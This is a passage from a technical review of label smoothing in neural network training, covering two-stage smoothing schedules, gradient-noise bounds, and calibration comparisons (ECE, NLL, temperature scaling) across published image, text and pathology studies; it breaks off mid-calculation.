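Xu and colleagues tested the method on the same ResNet-18 tasks they had used to compare constant smoothing with hard targets. They trained for 90 epochs on the dog and bird data sets, trying seven switching epochs on each, and for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, trying four. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column averages over every switching epoch they tried.

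| Data set | α | Hard targets | Smoothing throughout | Best two-stage result | Average two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 0.4 | 82.31 | 82.80 | 83.93 (switch after epoch 40) | 83.56 |
| CUB-2011 | 0.4 | 75.31 | 76.97 | 77.57 (after epoch 50) | 77.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 76.87 | 77.77 | 78.04 (after epoch 180) | 77.96 |

Picking the best switching epoch does not explain the gain over constant smoothing on Stanford Dogs, because all seven switching epochs did better, the worst of them by 0.34 points. On CUB-2011, six of the seven did better, and switching after epoch 20 did worse. The gain on CIFAR-100 is only 0.27 points, about 1.9 standard errors, without correcting for choosing the best of four.

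As before, the figures for dogs and birds are the highest test accuracy in each run. Xu and colleagues chose α to suit constant smoothing, which if anything puts the two-stage method at a disadvantage.

The switch also reversed the loss in top-5 accuracy that constant smoothing had caused. With a switch after epoch 40, top-5 accuracy was 0.85 points higher than with hard targets on CUB-2011 and 0.27 points higher on Stanford Dogs.

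In Xu and colleagues' plots, accuracy rises as soon as smoothing stops, which fits the idea that the bias from smoothing is harmful late in training. The two-stage runs also reach a lower loss, but this is weaker evidence of faster optimisation. Smoothing limits confidence, so removing it should lower the hard-target loss on correctly classified images anyway.

### Which δ do the experiments imply?

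The theorems set α = 1/(1 + δ), so δ = 1/α − 1. The α of 0.1 used on CIFAR-100 corresponds to δ = 9, and the α of 0.4 used on the dog and bird datasets corresponds to δ = 1.5. Both values of δ are above 1, where the theory predicts no speed-up. A δ below 1 would require α above 0.5, and the fast 1/ε² rate would require α close to 1. For example, δ = 0.01 gives α = 0.99. With ten classes, the target would then be nearly uniform, with 0.109 for the labelled class and 0.099 for each of the others.

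The proof allows other choices, however. Xu and colleagues substitute α = 1/(1 + δ) only in the last step, and before that the noise term holds for any α:

noise term = (1 − α)σ² + αδσ²

*Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound in this general form. With hard targets and the same learning rate, the noise term is σ². Any α therefore improves the bound if δ is below 1, but by at most a fraction α, which is 10% for α = 0.1 and 40% for α = 0.4. That might speed up training a little, but it is far smaller than the claimed change from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε².

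The general bound also implies that the best α is as large as possible when δ is below 1 and zero when δ is above 1. But in real networks, Guo, Ross and colleagues found that test error was lowest at intermediate values of α and changed surprisingly little between α = 0.02 and α = 0.8.

Xu and colleagues did not measure δ, but a small example gives some idea of it. Consider only the constants that a network adds to its logits, with ten equally common classes. Suppose the network gives the correct class of every example the same probability p and splits the rest evenly. The gradient on these constants is the prediction minus the target. It averages zero over the classes with any of the targets, and its squared length is proportional to the square of the difference between p and the correct class's target. This target is 1 for hard labels, 0.1 for the uniform distribution and 0.91 for smoothing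 with α = 0.1. It follows that

δ = ((p − 0.1)/(1 − p))²

The last two columns give the noise with smoothing as a multiple of the noise with hard targets.

| Probability of the correct class, p | δ | Noise according to the bound | Actual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 7.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 7,921 | 793 | 64 |

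In this example δ is far from constant, starting at zero and passing 1 before the network becomes confident in its training labels. Smoothing continues to reduce the noise long after that, because the hard-target and uniform gradients point in opposite directions and partly cancel, which the bound doesn't account for. Smoothing adds noise only when p exceeds 0.955. A δ above 1 therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, and the example supports switching to hard targets late in training. But the example covers only a tiny fraction of a network's parameters, and its symmetry removes the bias that smoothing causes elsewhere.

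Xu and colleagues test the role of δ only indirectly, in a CIFAR-100 experiment that replaces the uniform distribution with the predictions of a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 77.77% to 78.07% with constant smoothing, and from 78.04% to 78.55% with the best two-stage schedule. They suggest that the predictions have a smaller δ. But the predictions also contain information about which classes resemble each other, which could improve accuracy without speeding up training.

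### Later schedules

Later studies support the idea that the timing of smoothing matters, but they do not consistently support switching from smoothing to hard targets. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the two-stage method independently in *Rethinking Label Smoothing on Multi-hop Question Answering*, using HotpotQA, a task that requires a model to combine information from several documents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, with four random seeds, and compared hard targets, constant smoothing at α = 0.1, a switch to hard targets after four epochs, and a linear decline in α of 0.01 per epoch.

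For predicting which sentences support an answer, neither constant smoothing nor the two-stage method had a clear advantage over hard targets, and both sometimes did worse, but the linear decline helped. All three kinds of smoothing helped with extracting the answer itself. Yin and colleagues think the abrupt change of targets in the two-stage method can disrupt training. The linear decline also worked best for retrieving relevant documents, but training for that task lasted only eight epochs, so α never fell below about 0.03. The retrieval result therefore supports weakening smoothing over time but can't show whether removing it is useful. *Confidence-Aware Paced-Curriculum Learning by Label Smoothing for Surgical Scene Understanding* (2022) proposes a similar gradual decline, in which α shrinks every epoch.

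Chen, Wei and colleagues instead alternated between one epoch of hard targets and one of smoothed targets. They used CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. They froze the model and trained only a few vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a". They trained on half of the classes in each of 11 data sets and tested on both these base classes and the new ones. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three seeds.

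| Training targets | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 82.69 | 63.23 | 71.66 |
| Smoothed | 82.24 | 62.32 | 70.91 |
| Both losses in every step | 82.27 | 63.51 | 71.68 |
| Hard and smoothed in alternate epochs | 82.42 | 65.19 | 72.80 |

The third row, which adds the two losses, is a useful control. If they have equal weight, their sum is the same as constant smoothing with half the α, except that the loss is twice as large. Alternating epochs have the same average α but did better on new classes, so the gain seems to come from the schedule and not simply from weaker smoothing.

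Chen, Wei and colleagues use the variance bound to explain the advantage of alternating over constant smoothing. They assume, but did not measure, that δ is above 1 for the uniform distribution. In that case, however, the same bound is lowest when training uses only hard targets. Accuracy on the base classes follows the order the bound predicts, although the differences are small. On new classes, alternating beat hard targets by almost two points, which the bound cannot explain.

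Increasing α during training can also work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, raising it steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 reached 76.16% accuracy, compared with 75.91% for a constant 0.1. They reasoned that a network becomes more confident as it trains and so needs stronger smoothing later, which is the opposite of Xu and colleagues' advice. The gain is small, and they did not compare the schedule with a constant α of 0.15, so the improvement may come from the higher average α.

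Guo, Ross and colleagues explain faster training by the curvature of the smoothed loss. Their explanation doesn't involve gradient noise and gives no reason to remove smoothing later. It also concerns how quickly training reaches the minimum of the smoothed loss, whereas Xu and colleagues measure progress on the hard-target loss. A network could therefore reach the smoothed loss's minimum faster and still stall on the hard-target loss.

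## Calibration without any correction after training

Label smoothing affects confidence more directly than accuracy, because it sets a target confidence of 1 − α + α/K for K classes, regardless of the network's accuracy on new data. Smoothing should therefore improve calibration in networks that are overconfident when trained with hard targets, and it can worsen it in networks that are well calibrated or underconfident. Most published comparisons fit this pattern. The comparisons below use each network as trained, and tuning a temperature afterwards changes some of their conclusions.

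### Target confidence and error rate

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target confidence is 0.91. Suppose a network's average confidence on test images is also 0.91. If the network classifies 91% of them correctly, its confidence matches its accuracy overall. At 97% accuracy it is underconfident by 6 points, and at 85% it is overconfident by 6 points.

ECE can't be smaller than this overall gap. It averages the absolute gaps in the bins, and an average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average:

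ECE ≥ |accuracy − average confidence|

The two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

Setting the target confidence equal to the accuracy gives a simple rule for choosing the smoothing strength:

α = error rate × K/(K − 1)

With many classes, the rule gives an α almost equal to the error rate. It assumes that confidence on new inputs stays at the training target, but confidence usually drops because new images cluster less tightly than training images, as in Müller and colleagues' plots. The best α is therefore usually lower than the one the rule gives.

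### Gains for overconfident networks

Müller and colleagues tested smoothing on two image classifiers that were clearly overconfident when trained with hard targets. Smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and about half on ImageNet, where they had not tuned α extensively. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the error, averaged over five runs, on all four of their data sets. The table gives ECE in per cent, computed with 15 bins.

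| Source | Data set | Network | α | Hard targets | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Müller and colleagues | ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | SVHN | ResNet-32 | 0.01 | 3.03 ± 0.16 | 1.84 ± 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 0.05 | 6.43 ± 0.23 | 2.72 ± 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 0.09 | 19.53 ± 0.36 | 2.27 ± 0.48 |
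| Wang and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | 8-layer CNN | 0.09 | 20.82 ± 0.93 | 5.85 ± 0.64 |

(For 20 Newsgroups, α is the value that Wang and colleagues list with these results.)

Wang and colleagues chose α by its ECE on the test data, which makes smoothing look better than it is. Picking the best of five strengths this way probably biases the result by a few tenths of a point at most, far too little to explain the ECE reductions of about 4 to 17 points on three of the data sets. The reduction on SVHN is only 1.2 points, but even that is several times the spread between runs. The selection matters more for what a user can expect, because these results are for a well-chosen α, and someone who uses the usual 0.1 without checking may get a much higher ECE.

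Other ways of restraining confidence also lowered ECE. On CIFAR-100, focal loss reduced it to 2.34%, about the same as smoothing, and a penalty on logit size reduced it to 8.07%. Focal loss lowered accuracy more than smoothing did, by 4.3 points relative to hard targets on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 points on 20 Newsgroups.

A network with a low ECE could still be miscalibrated on some kinds of examples. In Wang and colleagues' reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was still overconfident on its lower-confidence predictions. They conclude that smoothing at certain strengths brings average confidence into line with accuracy, but does not adjust confidence finely enough to separate easy examples from hard ones.

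### The best strength varies

The simple rule can be checked against the strengths that gave Wang and colleagues the lowest ECE.

| Data set | Error rate with smoothing | α from the rule | Best α tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.8% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 27.2% | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The rule puts the data sets in roughly the right order but overstates α by a factor of two to five. (Wang and colleagues tested no α above 0.09, so a somewhat larger value might have been better on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups.) The rule overstates α because confidence drops on new data. On CIFAR-100, the target confidence was 91.1%, but the average confidence on test images must have been between 61.5% and 66.0%, since the accuracy was 63.7% and the ECE only 2.3%.

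Wang and colleagues then varied accuracy within a single data set by training networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested 25 values of α from 0.01 to 0.25. The best value kept falling as the training set grew and the networks became more accurate. An α tuned on a small pilot set could therefore be too high for the full data.

In their sweep, a small change in α could also raise ECE sharply, and no single strength suited all four data sets. Accuracy was less sensitive. Apart from the failed run on 20 Newsgroups, it varied by about a point or less across the same five strengths.

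The network matters as well as the data. In *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) compared hard targets with smoothing at α = 0.05, using networks that another group had already trained. They tested one network per setting on 5,000 images. The table gives ECE and accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Network | ECE, hard targets | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, hard targets | Accuracy, smoothed |
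|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 4.53 | 1.65 | 94.92 | 94.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.73 | 2.20 | 94.82 | 94.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.26 | 3.07 | 95.02 | 94.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 3.25 | 4.33 | 96.12 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 20.90 | 13.27 | 75.32 | 75.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 19.76 | 11.44 | 76.44 | 75.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 18.14 | 8.15 | 76.00 | 76.18 |
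| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 16.28 | 5.27 | 78.26 | 78.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 15.98 | 15.73 | 49.98 | 53.62 |

On CIFAR-100, the same α gave ECEs from 5% to 13% across four networks with similar accuracy. Müller and colleagues' ResNet-56 reached 2.4% with that α on the same data set. The data set and error rate are therefore not enough to predict the best α.

### Losses and near-ties

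Smoothing made calibration worse for one of the nine networks, the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, which had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy of the nine when trained with hard targets. The smoothed version was almost certainly underconfident, with an average confidence of around 91%. Its ECE was 4.33% and its error rate was 4.34%, so overconfidence could explain the ECE only if the average confidence were practically 100%, which is implausible with a training target of 0.955 for the correct class.

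Smoothing with α = 0.05 was too strong for this network because confidence on test images fell below the target, even though the simple rule gave almost exactly that value. The rise in ECE is only about one point and comes from a single pair of networks, but it is what we would expect from the mechanism when there is little overconfidence to remove.

The near-tie on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small images, is harder to interpret. Accuracy was about 50% with hard targets and 54% with smoothing, so the rule would give an α far above 0.05. The smoothed network may have stayed overconfident or become underconfident by a similar amount, and ECE would be the same in either case.

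EfficientNet-B8, a large ImageNet classifier trained with α = 0.1, is a clearer case of underconfidence. Vasilev and D'yakonov measured an accuracy of 85.5% and an ECE of 9.0%. Most of its predictions had a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 but were correct more often than that. Vasilev and D'yakonov suggest that label smoothing is the cause, but they had no hard-target version to compare, so other parts of the training may have contributed.

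### Newer architectures and pre-trained models

The case for using label smoothing to improve calibration rests on Guo and colleagues' finding that modern networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether this was still true of newer image classifiers. They measured 180 models from 16 families. Three of these families had learned from large labelled data sets before training on ImageNet: vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolutions nor attention) and BiT (a group of ResNets). All three were accurate and well calibrated without any correction, compared with AlexNet and the networks Guo and colleagues studied.

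Large-scale pre-training didn't seem to be the main reason for good calibration. BiT models pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images became more accurate with more data, but their calibration did not consistently improve. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more. Their study weakens the usual reason for using label smoothing, although it didn't test the technique.

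A newer architecture does not guarantee good calibration, though. Bahavan and colleagues fine-tuned two ImageNet models on photographs of aircraft and birds, with one seed per setting. They reused α = 0.05 from their work on Tiny ImageNet without tuning it for these data sets. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Data set | Model | Hard targets | Smoothed | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
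| FGVC-Aircraft | ResNet-101 | 4.79 | 3.01 | 88.39 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | ViT-B/16 | 25.62 | 20.53 | 69.21 |
| CUB-2011 | ResNet-101 | 12.12 | 3.51 | 71.72 |
| CUB-2011 | ViT-B/16 | 26.90 | 5.36 | 82.74 |

With hard targets, the vision transformer was far worse calibrated than the older ResNet on both data sets. Fine-tuning on a small data set can evidently bring overconfidence back. The large improvement on birds is not good evidence for smoothing, because the hard-target run had probably trained badly.

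On aircraft images, most of the transformer's calibration error remained after smoothing. If the remaining error is all overconfidence, average confidence was about 90%, while accuracy was only 69%. Confidence on new images therefore stayed fairly close to the 95% target, unlike in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, and α = 0.05 was much too weak to correct the overconfidence.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. This usually raises accuracy, but the ensemble's confidence (its largest predicted probability) is never greater than the average confidence of its members. For example, if two ten-class networks each give 0.91 to a different class and 0.01 to every other class, their ensemble gives each of the two favoured classes a probability of 0.46.

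Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident. If label smoothing has already calibrated each member, averaging is likely to make the ensemble underconfident.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, observed this on CIFAR-10. They used a Wide-ResNet-28-10 and three kinds of ensemble:

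- a deep ensemble of four networks trained from different starting weights
- BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights
- MC dropout, which averages 20 predictions from one network with different parts switched off at random

Smoothing raised the ECE of all three, most at strengths of 0.2 and above. The increase at high strengths is unsurprising, because a target below about 0.8 is far too low for a network that classifies more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. But smoothing did not help ensembles at lower strengths either, even though it often helps a single network on this data set. Wen and colleagues cite similar results from Qin and colleagues (2020), who found that adjusting the confidence of smoothed ensembles corrected the problem.

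### Mixup

Mixup also softens the targets, by blending labels. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) compared it with hard targets, label smoothing and the confidence penalty on several image data sets. Smoothing and mixup both generally lowered the ECE of single networks, and mixup usually lowered it more. The best smoothing strengths were between 0.05 and 0.1. On ImageNet, mixup was better for the deeper network, ResNeXt-101, but not for ResNet-50. Wen and colleagues quote the ResNet-50 results as an ECE of 1.8% with smoothing and 3.2% with mixup.

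Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the extra variety of training images explains part of mixup's calibration benefit. They blended images as usual but gave each blend a hard label, the class of the image that contributed more, and the benefit did not appear. This is good evidence that soft targets themselves reduce overconfidence, even when they are not uniform.

It is also possible to have too much mixup. As its strength increased, ECE first fell and then rose, because the networks became underconfident. A second measure, overconfidence error, kept falling:

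overconfidence error = average over bins of confidence × max(confidence − accuracy, 0)

This average weights each bin by its number of predictions, as ECE does. Bins where accuracy exceeds confidence count as zero, so the measure cannot detect underconfidence. If a study reported only overconfidence error, any method that lowers confidence would look good, however underconfident it made the model.

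Mixup, like label smoothing, can worsen the calibration of ensembles. Wen and colleagues found that it did so for all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while improving their accuracy. In their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100, only the models trained with mixup were underconfident, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network. The harm was slight on ImageNet, where the ECE of BatchEnsemble rose from 2.0% to 2.1%.

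These experiments tested mixup and label smoothing separately. Using both on one network would lower the targets twice, so an α that works well without mixup is probably too large with it.

### How binning changes the comparison

The choice of bins can matter more for smoothed networks than for hard-target ones. When all bins are overconfident, or all are underconfident, ECE equals the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so moving the bin boundaries doesn't change it. Hard-target networks come close to this case because they are often overconfident at almost every level of confidence. Smoothed networks tend to make both overconfident and underconfident predictions, and these errors can cancel within a bin.

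For example, with fifteen equal-width bins, one bin runs from 0.867 to 0.933. Suppose half of its predictions have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.80, and the other half have confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.99. The bin's average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.895, a gap of only 0.005. If a boundary separated the two halves, their gaps would be 0.08 and 0.07.

Equal-width bins make this more likely when smoothing concentrates many predictions in a narrow range near the target. Adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, divide a crowded range more finely. Bahavan and colleagues report calibration error for both types of binning, with 15 bins. They used α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on the other data sets. The table gives the errors in per cent. As with accuracy, the hard-target results come from an earlier paper.

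| Data set | Network | Hard targets, equal-width | Hard targets, adaptive | Smoothed, equal-width | Smoothed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 4.97 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 5.84 | 3.59 | 4.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 5.73 | 3.07 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 13.59 | 13.54 | 5.42 | 5.72 |
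| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 12.94 | 12.94 | 6.08 | 8.87 |

For hard targets, the calibration errors from equal-width and adaptive bins differ by at most 0.05 points. For smoothed networks, they differ by up to 2.8 points, and adaptive bins give the higher error in five of the six cases. Averaged over all six, smoothing cuts the error by 51% with equal-width bins and by 41% with adaptive bins. Smoothing still helps in every row, but equal-width bins exaggerate the improvement.

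Bahavan and colleagues also divided ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. Networks trained on hard targets had almost no underconfidence. Smoothing reduced the overconfident part but substantially increased the underconfident part, producing a mixture of errors that can cancel each other.

The hard-target baseline can also vary widely between training recipes. The ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet had an ECE of 3.73% in this table and 15.98% in Vasilev and D'yakonov's study. A result from one recipe is therefore weak evidence of what another would give, even with the same network and data set.

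### Comparisons by negative log-likelihood

Horowitz and Gal (2026) chose NLL as their main measure in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, partly because it doesn't use bins and partly because strong regularization can lower ECE while making accuracy and NLL worse. They selected α by NLL on validation data and compared label smoothing with hard targets on image, text and tabular data. The values below are averages over several seeds, with standard deviations.

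| Data set | Model | NLL, hard targets | NLL, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.207 ± 0.009 | 0.229 ± 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.197 ± 0.008 | 0.184 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.878 ± 0.025 | 0.897 ± 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 0.879 ± 0.005 | 0.839 ± 0.009 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1.470 ± 0.025 | 1.482 ± 0.025 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CNN | 0.813 ± 0.050 | 0.641 ± 0.021 |
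| Amazon reviews, two classes | Small network on frozen RoBERTa features | 0.225 ± 0.001 | 0.223 ± 0.001 |
| Helena (tabular) | Small network | 2.565 ± 0.003 | 2.550 ± 0.008 |
| Jannis (tabular) | Small network | 0.713 ± 0.000 | 0.717 ± 0.004 |
| Covertype (tabular) | Small network | 0.252 ± 0.003 | 0.277 ± 0.004 |

Smoothing lowers NLL in five rows and raises it in the other five. Several of the differences are within the spread between seeds. The largest improvement is on 20 Newsgroups, where Wang and colleagues had also found severe overconfidence with hard targets. The clearest increases in NLL are on Covertype and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

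The NLL results are much less favourable than the ECE results, even though Horowitz and Gal chose α to suit NLL. NLL also depends on how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones, so smoothing could have brought average confidence closer to accuracy in some of these tasks and still raised NLL. On images, smoothing lowered NLL for both Wide-ResNets but raised it for the two ResNet-50s whose NLL changed on CIFAR data. Vasilev and D'yakonov, however, found that a Wide-ResNet was the only network harmed on CIFAR-10, so wider networks do not consistently benefit more or less.

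### Images on which experts disagree

In standard image data sets, the correct class is usually clear to a person, and a confidence close to 1 can be justified. Medical images are often ambiguous. Wei, Torresani and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing*, studied MHIST, a set of 3,152 microscope images of colorectal polyps. Seven pathologists assigned each image to one of two types, and the majority vote is the label. (These researchers are a different group from the Wei and colleagues who proposed negative smoothing for noisy labels.)

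They trained a ResNet on 2,175 images and tested it on the other 977, using ten seeds. Besides ordinary smoothing, they tried three kinds of target that depend on how many pathologists agreed. The linear version replaces the one-hot label with the share of votes:

target for a class = (1 − α) × votes/7 + α/2

The nonlinear version passes the share of votes through an S-shaped curve, and the piecewise version has separate straight sections for majority and minority votes. The table also includes a replication by Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*. Hassanpour worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. ECE is in per cent.

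| Training targets | ECE, original study | ECE, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 8.9 ± 1.4 | 9.1 ± 1.5 |
| Smoothed | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Linear in votes | 5.3 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |
| Piecewise in votes | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Nonlinear in votes | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 3.0 ± 0.7 |

Ordinary smoothing removed almost two-thirds of the calibration error without any information about disagreement. The best vote-based targets reduced it by another 0.4 points, less than the spread between seeds. The original study chose each method's strength using test-set results, so a difference this small could be due to that selection.

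The linear targets did worse than ordinary smoothing, although they reflect the pathologists' votes most literally. This may be because ECE counts the majority vote as the correct answer. When four of seven pathologists choose a type, its linear target with α = 0.1 is only 0.56, so a network that learned to predict the majority in such cases would look underconfident. A test against the actual distribution of votes might rank the methods differently.

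Liu and Hassanpour then tested eight pre-trained image models, seven of them built for pathology. They froze each model and trained only a linear classifier on its features, with hard targets or with α = 0.1. Smoothing lowered the average ECE on MHIST from 3.5% to 3.0%. On two other sets of tissue images, the average fell from 4.5% to 4.0% and from 5.2% to 4.6%, and every model improved. The gains are consistent but small, and the error was already low without smoothing.

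Calibration was worse on the 164 test images where the vote was four to three than on the test set overall. On those images, the average ECE was 19.1% with hard targets and 15.1% with smoothing. The piecewise form of the targets based on the real votes lowered it to 12.3%.

These figures overstate the true calibration error, because 164 images are too few for 15 bins. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, the share of positive cases in a bin of n predictions differs from their average probability p by chance. The typical size of the difference is

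√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

If the predictions were spread evenly over the bins, each bin would hold about 11 images, and a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ECE of about 9%. Repeating the training with ten seeds does not remove this error, because the test images stay the same. Roughly half of the 19.1% could therefore come from the small sample. The reduction from smoothing is probably real, but its size relative to the true calibration error is uncertain.

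## Calibration after temperature scaling

Anyone with held-out labelled data can fit a temperature after training, so the right baseline for label smoothing is a hard-target network with its own fitted temperature. In most published comparisons, smoothing does not give better calibration than this baseline, although it sometimes matches it.

### Comparisons with fitted temperatures

Wang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the same networks, in which label smoothing had lowered ECE by up to 17 points before any correction. They chose each temperature on validation data from a grid between 0.01 and 10, and separately tried histogram binning with 15 bins. The table gives ECE in per cent over five runs, and the average fitted temperature T.

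| Data set | Scaled, hard targets | Scaled, smoothed | Binned, hard targets | Binned, smoothed | T, hard targets | T, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.72 ± 0.26 | 1.35 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.21 | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 ± 0.19 | 2.54 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.21 | 2.51 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.35 ± 0.19 | 1.37 ± 0.27 | 1.27 ± 0.27 | 2.01 ± 0.22 | 2.19 | 1.04 |
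| 20 Newsgroups | 3.11 ± 0.33 | 5.22 ± 0.60 | 2.52 ± 0.47 | 2.67 ± 0.82 | 4.18 | 1.06 |

After temperature scaling, hard targets have lower ECE than label smoothing on three of the four data sets, by at least five standard errors each time, and the two tie on CIFAR-100. After histogram binning, hard targets are clearly better only on CIFAR-100, and the differences on the other three data sets are within the noise.

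The smoothed networks' temperatures were all close to 1, so scaling had little effect on their calibration. On CIFAR-10, it lowered their ECE from 2.72% to 2.54%, while the hard-target networks' ECE fell from 6.43% to 0.95%.

Wang and colleagues chose the smoothing strength α that gave the lowest ECE before scaling, which could put smoothing at a disadvantage afterwards. But their post-scaling ECEs for every strength show that a different choice would rarely have helped.

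| Data set | Hard targets | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.07 | α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3.11 | 3.54 | 4.75 | 4.72 | 5.22 | 3.01 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, even the weakest smoothing gives worse calibration than no smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the smoothing strength hardly matters. The one favourable result on 20 Newsgroups, at α = 0.09, is odd because the ECE before scaling jumps from 5.85% to 17.06% there. Either that row contains a mistake or training behaved very differently at that strength.

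The tie on CIFAR-100 also depends on the network. With the smaller training batches that raised accuracy, ResNet-32 still had nearly the same ECE with hard targets (1.24%) and smoothing (1.32%), but the deeper ResNet-110 had an ECE of 1.61% with hard targets and 3.30% with smoothing.

Müller and colleagues had published figures showing the same pattern two years earlier. Their hard-target networks reached an ECE of 0.021 on CIFAR-100 with T = 1.9, and 0.022 on ImageNet with T = 1.4. The smoothed networks had 0.024 and 0.035. They concluded that smoothing can calibrate a network without temperature scaling, which is fair for CIFAR-100. But they did not fit temperatures for the smoothed networks or tune α much on ImageNet, so the larger ImageNet gap may overstate the difference.

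Two other groups fitted temperatures for both kinds of network, with smoothing at α = 0.05. Guo, Ross and colleagues used the networks from their study of feature clusters. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, compared smoothing with a variant of their own. The table gives ECE in per cent, with temperatures in brackets.

| Source | Data set | Hard targets, as trained | Hard targets, scaled | Smoothed, as trained | Smoothed, scaled |
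|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Ross and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 1.41 (1.4) | 3.78 | 1.89 (0.9) |
| Guo, Ross and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 5.56 (1.3) | 6.73 | 6.52 (1.1) |
| Guo, Ross and colleagues | STL-10 | 10.51 | 1.30 (1.5) | 12.51 | 2.12 (0.6) |
| Liu and colleagues | CUB-2011 | 6.75 | 2.00 (1.2) | 5.16 | 3.05 (0.9) |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 Newsgroups | 22.75 | 3.01 (3.1) | 8.07 | 3.69 (1.2) |

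Before temperature scaling, the smoothed network has the lower ECE in four of the five rows, but after scaling it has the higher ECE in all five. The gaps after scaling are only 0.5 to 1.1 points, with no measure of spread, so no single row is strong evidence, though all five point in the same direction. Reliability plots by Guo, Ross and colleagues for CIFAR-10 also show that, after scaling, the hard-target network is calibrated about as well as the smoothed one, or better.

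A slightly higher ECE can still be worth accepting for better accuracy. On the bird photographs of CUB-2011, Liu and colleagues' smoothed network was 74.5% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the hard-target one, and temperature scaling does not change either figure.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Wang and colleagues propose that smoothing removes information about which examples are hard. A two-class example shows why that would matter. Suppose a test set has two groups of equal size, and a network is right on 95% of the easy group and 65% of the hard group. If it has a confidence of 0.8 on every example, its confidence equals its overall accuracy and its ECE is zero. Its NLL is

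−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500

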